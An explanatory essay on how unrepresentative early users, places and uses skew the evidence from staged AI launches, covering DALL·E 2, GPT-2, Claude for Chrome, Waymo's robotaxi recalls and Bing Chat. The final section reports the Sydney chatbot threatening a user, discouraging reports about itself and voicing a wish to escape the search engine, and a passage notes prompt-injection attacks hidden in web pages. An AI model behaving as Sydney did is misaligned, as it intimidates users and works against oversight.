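# Unrepresentative early cohorts in staged AI launches

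## What is a staged launch, and who is let in first?

Companies that build AI products often open them to a small group first and use what happens there to judge whether a wider launch will be safe. OpenAI did this in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. About 400 people got access first. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, 200 of them were OpenAI employees and another 165 were "company friends" (board members, a few people from Microsoft, and friends and family of the staff). The rest included ten creatives and a few researchers. Roughly nine in ten of the first users therefore worked for OpenAI or had some tie to it.

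By September of that year anyone could sign up, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) put the number of active users at more than 1.5 million. (The same announcement gives the first group as 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. Perhaps it leaves out the employees. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), which appeared during the preview, also has about 400.)

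OpenAI began to widen access in May, citing the early users' record. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reported for the company that these users had made over 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible breaches of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, or fewer than 15 breaches per 100,000 such images. This is a good record, but it mostly reflects how OpenAI's staff and their friends used the product.

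### The basic terms

A *staged launch* opens a product to successively larger groups, places or uses, with a decision between stages. The *early cohort* is the people, places and uses that the first stages cover. The *target population* is those the product will reach after the next expansion, so it changes at every step. For DALL·E 2, it was a few thousand people from a waitlist in May 2022 and a million from the waitlist in July. *General availability* begins when anyone in a market can use the product without an invitation or special status.

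Places and uses belong in these definitions because a launch can leave them out as well as people. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, most of the riders were Tesla-friendly influencers from out of town, as Fortune (2025) reported. The cars kept to one area in the south of the city and ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Outlook Business (2025) found a warning in the terms of service that bad weather might limit or stop the rides. Limits like these roughly illustrate an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) in which engineers have designed an automated system to work. Tesla's early launch left out both night-shift workers who wanted a ride at 2 a.m. and the street conditions at that hour.

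Evidence about a system's safety also comes from *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail in order to find its faults. OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to do this to DALL·E 2 in February 2022, and one of their main suggestions, according to Vox, was to limit the first release to trusted users. Red-team findings, laboratory tests and the record of an early cohort can all serve as evidence in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

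### The inference from one stage to the next

Between stages somebody has to decide whether to go on, and the reasoning at that point is nearly always the same. Written out in full, it runs:

1. In stage one, harm occurred at a low rate.
2. Stage two will resemble stage one in whatever affects risk.
3. So harm in stage two will also occur at a low rate, and the expansion is acceptable.

When companies announce a wider launch, they usually report the early users' results and the decision to expand, but not the assumption that later users will resemble the early ones. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the reported results are accurate. Statisticians call this error *selection bias*, which occurs when the people observed differ from the people about whom someone draws a conclusion.

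The premise requires the two groups to match only in ways that affect safety: what people ask for, how hard they try to get round the filters, how easily a bad output can hurt them, and what they do with an image once they have it. An OpenAI employee using DALL·E 2 has little reason to fake a photograph of a politician and post it, and could lose their job for doing so. Among 1.5 million users from outside the company, somebody may well want to.

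Rules can also differ between stages. OpenAI asked early DALL·E users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and it allowed only non-commercial use. In July 2022 it gave users full commercial rights, as OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) explains, but it also tightened the filters and began to reject uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. New uses might raise the rate of harm above the rate found in the preview, and better filters might lower it, so a low rate in the preview is not enough to tell whether the later rate will be higher or lower.

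Even if the premise holds exactly and the flag rate therefore carries over, the number of flagged images will not stay small. By September users were making over 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared 2 million a day, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 1,000 flagged images daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the images are and how many the company's reviewers can handle, which have little to do with who was in the early cohort.

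### The usual first groups

Developers fill the first stages of a launch in a few common ways. The differences in the last column come mostly from how the company picks the group, and the importance of each difference varies by product.

| First group | How the developer chooses it | One difference from the mass public |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They work for the company and try the product before outsiders do | They know the rules and have a job to lose |
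| Expert testers | The company invites them for their skill at finding faults | They want to break the product, where most people want to get something done with it |
| Waitlisted enthusiasts | They sign up, and the company admits them in batches | They heard of the product early and wanted it enough to queue |
| Subscribers | They already pay for a plan, sometimes the dearest one | They can afford the fee and know the company's other products |
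| Developers | They apply to build on the system, and the company may review their plans | They can program |
| Enterprises | The company selects organizations and sets conditions for them | Staff use the product at work, under an employer's supervision |
| One city | The company picks the area and the hours of service | One road layout and one climate |
| One country | The company opens one national market before others | One legal system and a limited set of languages |

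A single launch can span several rows of the table. DALL·E 2 went to outside experts in February 2022, then to employees and friends in the spring, then to up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist, then to a million people from the same waitlist, and finally to everyone.

An expansion can also stay within one row. In August 2025 Anthropic launched a browser extension that lets Claude click, read and fill in forms on websites. Its staff had already used early versions. The first outside users were 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. Three weeks later Anthropic expanded access to 10,000 Max subscribers, according to its *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025). That is ten times as many people but much the same kind of person, so it is fairly safe to assume that the larger group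 resembles the smaller one. The assumption would be much less safe if the next step opened the extension to anyone with a browser. Enterprise launches can grow the same way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 partner organizations to the original 50 or so for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the partners use to look for security flaws in software.

### Admission, heavy use and reporting

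When people call the first group "unrepresentative", they are usually talking about whom the company admitted. They often confuse admission with two selections that happen later. Some of those admitted use the product far more than others, and only some of those who run into a problem report it.

DALL·E 2 shows why heavy use matters. If 400 people made 3 million images, they averaged 7,500 each. Over two months, which is longer than the preview had run by most accounts, that is about 125 images per person per day. In September the average was about 1.3. The comparison is rough. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* noted that each prompt returned ten images at first and later six, and by July it returned four. From July users also had to pay after using up their free credits, and 15 free credits a month come to about two images a day, so price may account for much of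 the drop. OpenAI may also have let in more than 400 people by mid-May, but even 2,000 users would have averaged 25 images a day each, which is still very heavy use.

Heavy use distorts the evidence because companies often count harms per image, per message or per mile. A user who makes 5,000 harmless landscapes adds 5,000 images to the denominator, while someone who tries the product once, gets something disturbing and leaves adds only one. Even if a company admitted people by lottery and the early cohort matched the public in every way, a per-image rate would still mainly describe the enthusiasts among them.

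Reporting filters the results further. Jang says OpenAI asked early users to flag problematic images, and the company also ran an automated detection system. The published rate covers only images that users downloaded or shared, so it would exclude anyone who got an ugly result and closed the window.

On Tesla's first day in Austin, one of the cars began a left turn, swerved back, and briefly drove in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. The rider, Rob Maurer, used to host a podcast about Tesla. He openly said that the car was on the wrong side of the double yellow lines, but that "this wasn't a safety issue" because no vehicles were in sight, although a car behind had honked. He may be right, but the driver who honked might have described it differently, and that driver was not an invited rider and presumably had no audience. Tesla published no figures for the day, as Fortune reported, though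 a screen in a photograph of the command centre showed 112 rides and 499 miles. The public record therefore consisted largely of what the invited riders chose to share.

### From staged models to staged access

Staged launches entered AI with GPT-2, a model that writes paragraphs of text, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. Four research institutions had early access to larger versions under agreement, and everyone else got each size at the same time.

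Each step relied on inferring from a smaller model to a larger one, which assumes that the two are similar. On some measures they were not. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, against 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI tested all four sizes itself, so it did not have to extrapolate about detectability. It had less evidence about misuse. "Minimal evidence of misuse so far" was among the reasons for releasing the two larger models, and much of that evidence came from watching public forums. Solaiman and colleagues say that well-resourced groups, such as those with state backing, are hard to observe and could have been active unseen. People who plan serious misuse do not usually post about it, so reporting was a problem from the start.

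OpenAI began selecting users when it launched its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. It offered the model through an API, which let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) described the launch as "a private beta rather than general availability". Only approved customers could use the API, and only for approved purposes. Before an application went live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, how people might misuse it and who its end users would be. The waitlist lasted until November 2021, when OpenAI opened the API to developers in supported countries and credited better safeguards for the change (OpenAI, 2021).

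The terminology does not yet fully reflect this change. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) lists GPT-2 under "gradual or staged release" and treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate matter. She also reports that Stability AI's staged plan for its image generator Stable Diffusion failed. The company meant to offer the model on its own servers before releasing the weights (the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run a model), but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still slow the rollout or deny people access, and most of the later products in this history work that way. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 began in 2025 with limited invitations and restrictions on uploading pictures of realistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

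### Why developers stage their launches

Developers give two reasons, and they have hardly changed since 2020. A small launch limits harm, because fewer people can misuse the product or suffer from its faults and the company can watch them more closely. OpenAI said that it stopped at 400 users for DALL·E 2 partly so that humans could review the images. A small launch also teaches the company things that it could not have found out indoors. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that it was "valuable to get in contact with reality". (He mentioned competition as well: some researchers wanted the system out because others were catching up. That is a reason to launch, though, and not a reason to launch in stages.)

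These two aims can call for different people. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* states both. Its red team had hidden malicious instructions in web pages and emails, and even with new safeguards these attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, down from 23.6%. While that fault remains, a pilot of 1,000 people is much better than a launch to millions. Anthropic also wrote that internal testing could not reproduce the full complexity of how people browse. Yet it looked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it blocked financial sites. These precautions were sensible, but they meant Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about people who use the extension with a bank account or patient records open in the browser. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty with DALL·E 2. According to Analytics India Magazine, it acknowledged that a preview for so few people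 was not inclusive and might favour certain groups, but judged limited access to be right overall, at least as a starting point.

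## What did driverless cars show on easy streets, and what appeared later?

Driverless cars provide better evidence about early cohorts than image generators do, because people count both the cars' crashes and the miles they drive. Police also record where human drivers crash, so researchers can judge how dangerous the first streets were without relying on the driverless cars' record.

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The first Arizona fleet, of Chrysler Pacifica minivans, drove only in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb with a desert climate. It had covered 909,000 miles when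 Waymo retired it in May 2023. Its successor, a fleet of Jaguar I-PACEs, also drives in Scottsdale and downtown Phoenix.

Chandler, a dry suburb, was an easy place to drive compared with the places that followed, but for human drivers it was about as dangerous as the rest of its county.

### How dangerous were the first streets?

Researchers usually judge a driverless fleet against a *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers. Most earlier studies used the average rate for a whole county, which is misleading if the fleet keeps to the quiet parts of the county or to the busy ones. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, adjusted the benchmark to the places where Waymo's cars actually drove. They did it in four steps:

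1. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, or half a square mile.
2. For each cell, they divided the number of human crashes by the number of miles that people drove there. The crashes came from police reports for 2022 and the miles from federal traffic data. They counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which leaves out freeways.
3. They averaged the cells' crash rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo's cars drove in it.
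4. They divided the result by the ordinary county rate to get a multiplier.

If λ_s is the human crash rate in cell *s* and m_s is Waymo's mileage there, the adjusted benchmark is Σ(m_s × λ_s) / Σ m_s. It estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving over the county the way Waymo does. A multiplier above 1 means Waymo drives in places where people crash more often than average.

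Suppose a county has only two cells. Human drivers crash twice per million miles in the quiet cell and ten times per million miles downtown, and they do three quarters of their driving in the quiet cell, so the county average is 4 crashes per million miles. A fleet that does 90% of its driving in the quiet cell should be compared with a benchmark of 2.8, which is the county average times a multiplier of 0.7. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 25% below the county average but about 7% above that of human drivers on the same streets.

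Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, up to January 2023, were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood where people crash less than they do in the areas Waymo added later. The multiplier that adjusts the county's average crash rate for where the cars drove was then below 1.0. It rose as the cars moved into the busy northeast. Over all the miles to June 2024 it was 1.38, which raised the benchmark from the county average of 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles to 8.08.

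The risk for a human driver who followed Waymo from the Sunset into the later mix of streets would therefore have risen by more than 38%. At the start of 2023, the usual comparison with the county average made Waymo look safer than it was, but by the middle of 2024 it made Waymo look less safe than it was.

The change in Phoenix was smaller. The Chandler fleet had a multiplier of 1.01 (90% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.03), so Chandler was about average for Maricopa County. The Jaguars that replaced the minivans had a multiplier of 1.14. The move from Arizona to California was a much bigger step. Multiplying the county rate by 1.01 gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles for human drivers on Chandler's streets, against 8.1 on the streets Waymo used in San Francisco. This comparison is rough, but the true gap is probably wider, because some Californian police forces leave out crashes without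 injuries.

Crash rates vary with the time of day as well as the place. In San Francisco, Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6.30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when people crash more per mile. Human drivers did 24.1% of their driving during those hours in 2016. Adjusting for the time of day alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time of day together because the federal mileage data do not include the time of day.

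All five authors work for Waymo, and Waymo benefits from a higher benchmark, since it makes any given number of crashes look better. The method itself seems reasonable, and it doesn't always favour the company. In Los Angeles it raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 21% but left the one for serious injuries almost unchanged. Outsiders can also check much of the work. The human data are public, and Waymo began to publish its own mileage by cell in late 2024, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, point out. (They are Waymo employees too.)

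The more important limitation is that the method can only correct comparisons of driving that has already happened. It needs Waymo's mileage in each cell, and there is none for a city the cars have not yet served. It also measures difficulty by how often *people* crash, so a junction where tired drivers run red lights gets a high rate even though a computer doesn't get tired. The software may also go wrong on a quiet street with a school bus, where the human crash rate is low.

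### The crash record up to 2024

The best outside evidence on Waymo's crash rate is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study that IIHS published in July. It compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

Teoh and colleagues first had to make driverless and human crashes comparable. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless-car companies report even a scrape on the way into a car park, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers removed duplicate reports, along with incidents that took place off public roads or with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They then read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of which were driving without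 human supervision.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, with roughly 1.3 such crashes per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS also reports that it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark. If the human rate for San Francisco was an ordinary regional average, multiplying it by Chen and colleagues' 1.38 would raise Waymo's advantage there from 35% to about 53%. That is still well below the Phoenix figure, so a company that had only the Phoenix record would probably have overestimated its advantage in San Francisco.

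The overall figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 64 crashes. If the human rate is taken as exact, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Deciding which crashes count adds more uncertainty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar rule to the federal reports, and it counted 26.8% of crashes, while Teoh and colleagues counted 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would still be about 60%, and only a far larger error would erase it.

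IIHS reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, but injury figures need to be discounted more heavily because robotaxis often drive empty between fares, with no passengers to hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, driverless ones were less likely to injure someone than those with a human driver, and empty cars explained about 42% of that difference.

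Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. So we cannot tell from this study whether a rival that chose its streets differently did better or worse than Waymo.

The study period also ended before Waymo's cars carried the public on freeways, before the software release that Waymo blames for its school-bus failures, and before driverless service began in San Antonio. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the current data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

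### New places, more miles or new software?

The new location is the obvious explanation for a failure that appears after an expansion, but added mileage or a software change can also explain it. A fleet that drives more miles will encounter more rare events even if it stays in the same city. Companies also keep changing the software, so the system that fails in the second city may not be the one that did well in the first.

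Five of Waymo's recalls help distinguish between these explanations. Such a recall usually involves a software update or a limit on where the cars may go, and the cars need not return to a garage. Waymo had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which software each recall covered. Details of the two November 2026 recalls come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

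| Filed | Failure | Vehicles | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | Releases from 20 August 2025 until the fix of 5 November |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations, March 2022 to April 2026 |
| 2 July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Fifth generation, March 2022 to May 2026 |
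| 19 November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| 19 November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's hand signal | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

**School buses.** In the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to an August software release that changed how they predict what other road users will do. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September 2025 and finished updating the fleet on 17 November.

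This explains a cluster of cases in the autumn, but others happened before and after. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases beginning in May 2025, three months before the release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

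At least one of the later cases involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Remote assistants are part of the service too, and they have more questions to answer as the fleet grows.

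More miles may explain some of the rest. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week. Based on this mileage and talks with the company, NHTSA concluded that earlier incidents were very likely, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The early record may also have included few miles driven at the hours when school buses run. In San Francisco, Waymo did 9% of its driving between 6 and 9 a.m., compared with 15% for human drivers. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that Austin's school district asked the company to stay off the roads in the mornings and afternoons, when children travel.

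Austin's numbers make the case for new territory look stronger than it is. The school district there knew of 20 incidents by 5 December 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, compared with six in Atlanta. But the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses the year before, School Transportation News reported. A city without bus cameras could have had just as many incidents without detecting them.

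The same problem affects the comparison with human drivers, because the estimate for people covers all violations, while Waymo's count includes only those that somebody noticed. People pass stopped school buses about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate in Education Week (2026). Spread over the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive, this is about 13 violations per million miles, and Waymo's known rate is far lower. Waymo may well be better than people at stopping for school buses, as it claims, but we can't conclude that from these figures.

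A Waymo car running established software drove into a flood in San Antonio, a city where fully driverless operation had not yet begun in December 2025. On 20 April 2026 the car, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reported that the flood carried the car into a creek. In May Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

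The recall reaches back to March 2022, so Waymo did not blame a recent change. The cars presumably had this weakness for years without meeting the conditions that exposed it. More driving in Phoenix could eventually have exposed it, since the city has flash floods too. But severe weather was a gap in the early evidence. Waymo's cars did not operate in rain, fog or blowing sand above certain thresholds, and Chen and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no data on how much people drive in such weather. Flooded fast roads were close to being an *uncovered stratum*, a part of the target population with no members in the early cohort.

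Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrows the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive, to those the earlier evidence covers. The precaution is sensible, but it works only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood.

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A Waymo engineering director said that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity can differ too.

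Problems appeared later in freeway construction zones. In April 2026 Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

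The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. It tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, partly because one had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets.

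The best explanation here is new territory, if that includes new kinds of road. The cars were in cities where they already operated, but on roads that the published benchmark excludes. Old software doesn't explain the failures, since the July recall covers versions back to 2022. Two rounds of fixes failed, which suggests that closed lanes are a varied problem, because cones, signs, patrol cars and work vehicles can mark a closure in many ways.

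The clusters also affect the statistics because Waymos run the same software. If one misses a closure sign, the next may well miss it too, whereas a second human driver would probably see it. Seven entries in a day are therefore not independent events, and a long period without any beforehand is less reassuring than it would be for seven separate drivers.

The other recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing cars then hid the officer, the junction seemed clear, and the Waymo moved forward and hit another vehicle. Officers direct traffic in every city, and nothing in the accounts points to a new release as the cause. The crash looks like a rare combination of ordinary events, of the kind a fleet encounters when it drives enough miles.

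### How the recalls fit with the low crash rate

The recalls do not prove that the crash figures were wrong. The school-bus and freeway filings involved no collisions, the car in the San Antonio flood was empty, and Waymo linked only one crash to the problem with hand signals. Total accidents also grow with the fleet. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

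The low crash rate also doesn't show that the faults behind the recalls were minor, because an average can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. The IIHS figures imply about 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and about 4 for human drivers. Suppose that freeway work zones made up one mile in every thousand, and that Waymo's cars crashed there 40 times per million miles, ten times the human average. Waymo's overall rate would rise only to about 1.32, and its advantage would shrink from 68% to 67%. That change would be too small to notice, even though people working in those zones would be in serious danger.

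Deaths are even harder to assess. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, as Scanlon and colleagues note. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars kill fewer people. This is why the failures near school buses and road crews matter. They rarely cause a crash, but when they do, the victim is likely to be a child or a worker on foot.

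The early driving was therefore fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on surface streets, though the advantage was smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. It gave little reason to trust the cars on a flooded road or a partly closed freeway, and a million more miles on dry roads in Chandler would not have changed that.

### Riders, drivers and witnesses

A company distorts the evidence less by choosing its passengers than by choosing its streets, because passengers don't drive the cars. They do influence where and when the cars go, as Waymo's many evening miles suggest, and they decide what the public hears about the rides.

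Riders can react very differently to a driverless car's mistakes. Rob Maurer, the former podcast host who rode at Tesla's Austin launch, shrugged it off when his car was briefly in an oncoming lane. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding through a construction zone in a Waymo with his fiancée when he saw police in the distance and felt the car speed up. He told CBS News that he had thought, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." Slade's incident was different and may have been more dangerous, but a company that fills its first cars with admirers should expect to hear more reactions like Maurer's than like Slade's.

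The best evidence of the school-bus failures came from cameras on the buses, which belonged to a school district with no stake in Waymo's success. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, so evidence from people and equipment outside the vehicle would be needed even if the riders were perfectly representative.

The choice of first users matters much more for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to watch the road and take over. IIHS warns that this supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. If a company gave such a system first to owners with excellent driving records, a low crash rate would be partly due to how careful those owners were. Less careful owners would get the same software later, but the company would have no evidence of how well they supervise it.

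## What did the trial in India and Indonesia reveal before Bing Chat?

Microsoft had more warning of Bing Chat's problems than Waymo had of how its cars would behave on a flooded road. More than two months before Microsoft added the chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a test version had turned hostile. Microsoft seems to have missed the complaint, and within days of the launch users elsewhere met much the same behaviour.

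### From the first tests to the first limits

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, under the codename Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a company spokeswoman, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed this only after the launch. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI gave Microsoft a new language model much more powerful than GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT used in its early months. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, recounts in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that the new model inspired his team to build a chatbot into the search engine.

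On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's forum. Gupta had compared Sydney to a robot called Sofia, and the replies became rude. When Gupta mentioned reporting this, Sydney answered, "You cannot report me to anyone," and a few lines later, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user in the thread thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) describes a further example, posted on 5 December, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied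 that Elon Musk now owned it, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation.

Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify these transcripts, though both found them similar to what came later. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) likewise found "all of the same misbehaviour" in Gupta's post.

Microsoft opened its preview on 7 February 2023 to people from a waitlist. At first it set no limit on the length of a conversation, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By the following week people were sharing strange replies, and Willison (2023) quoted one in the headline of *Bing*, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". On its front page, the New York Times published a conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and the chatbot, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, told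 Roose it loved him and said it wanted to escape the search engine.

*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's account of the first seven days, was fairly positive. The company had testers in more than 169 countries, and 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. (Bloomberg reported 77%, which looks like an error.) But some people had chatted for two hours at a time. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

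On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns each and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said in a second post that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. When it raised the caps to 6 and 60 a few days later, it wrote that long and intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". On 22 February, less than a week after the first cap (Associated Press, 2023), it brought the chatbot to its phone apps, still with a waitlist.

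### What Microsoft confirmed and what others inferred

The claim about Indonesia is much weaker than the claim about India. It comes from Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, who drew attention to Gupta's post on 20 February. Schmidt wrote that "it seems as though" Microsoft had tried Sydney in both countries. Other outlets repeated the claim, including Digital Trends in *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*. Microsoft named neither country in its reply to Digital Trends' questions.

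Roulston's statement mentions only India. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year", and Indonesia may well have been one of them. But none of these accounts includes a complaint or a result from Indonesia. Everything outsiders know about the trial's findings comes from India, and nearly all of it from one forum thread.

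Some reporters also inferred that Microsoft launched with full knowledge of the fault. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* concludes from the company's testing that it "was aware of its flaws", but a company can run a test and fail to read the results. Parakhin said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix hostile replies dating back to November, which would mean somebody there knew. But in the statement Bloomberg quotes, Microsoft said more vaguely that the early tests had "helped to inform" the preview and that tuning continued.

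Microsoft took three years to confirm which model it had tested in India. In 2023 it described Sydney as a feature based on "earlier models". The February preview ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed that March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them, according to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A Microsoft spokesman had denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests involved GPT-4, but the company confirmed that they did after The New Yorker's article appeared.

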